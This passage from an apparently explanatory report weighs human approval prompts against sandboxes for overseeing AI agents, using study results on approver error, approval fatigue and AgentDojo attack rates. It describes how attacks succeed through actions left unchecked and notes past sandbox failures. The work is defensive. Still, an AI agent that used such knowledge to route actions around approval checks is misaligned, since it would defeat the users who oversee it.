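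The agent's explanation did not mislead the 15 models. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of them. People may behave differently. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, they approved 24 percent of unsafe requests even with the best display. For now, the safest choice is to leave the agent's explanation off the card or hide it until the user asks for it.

### Prompts, delay and sandboxes

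The software itself adds almost no delay. ASU took 3.5 milliseconds to prepare a request and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the response, excluding network time. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, it requested an average of 0.75 approvals per task, and all 97 tasks finished when a simulated approver responded. If a person took 33 seconds per request, the median for the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, approvals would take about 25 seconds per task, or 41 minutes for 100 tasks.

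Asking for approval less often saves time but leaves more actions unchecked. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more careless. Attacks succeeded in 62 percent of sessions when the system never asked, 35 percent when it asked about everything, and 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Under the last policy, most successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking depends on how quickly people tire, which the researchers had to assume.

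A sandbox takes a different approach and limits the damage from a wrong target. The expected loss from an action is roughly

$$\text{expected loss} = P(\text{wrong target}) \times \text{damage}.$$

Approvals reduce the number of wrong actions an agent takes, while a sandbox reduces the harm they do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 file edits, ten of them to the wrong file. A user who spent 33 seconds reviewing each edit would need more than nine hours and, at the 24 percent error rate, would still approve two or three of the wrong ones. If the agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the project, all ten wrong edits happen, but the original files are safe and the user doesn't have to answer any prompts.

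This works no matter what causes the mistake, including a misread name or a moved link, unless the sandbox fails. The earlier flaws in Cursor and Claude Code show that it may fail.

A sandbox is much less useful for emails and payments, which are meant to affect the outside world. Blocking the mail service stops the agent from sending the report to anyone, while allowing it lets the agent email either person named Alex. The sandbox can limit the number of messages or the size of a payment, but one message to the wrong Alex is enough to disclose the report. These actions are also the hardest to undo, so they are the best use of a user's limited attention and of an approval tied to the exact recipient.

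File edits also have to leave the sandbox eventually, when the user copies the finished work back to the real project. The user can then review all the changes together and give one approval that covers the hash of the complete set and the canonical path of every file it will replace. The software can check both before it writes anything.
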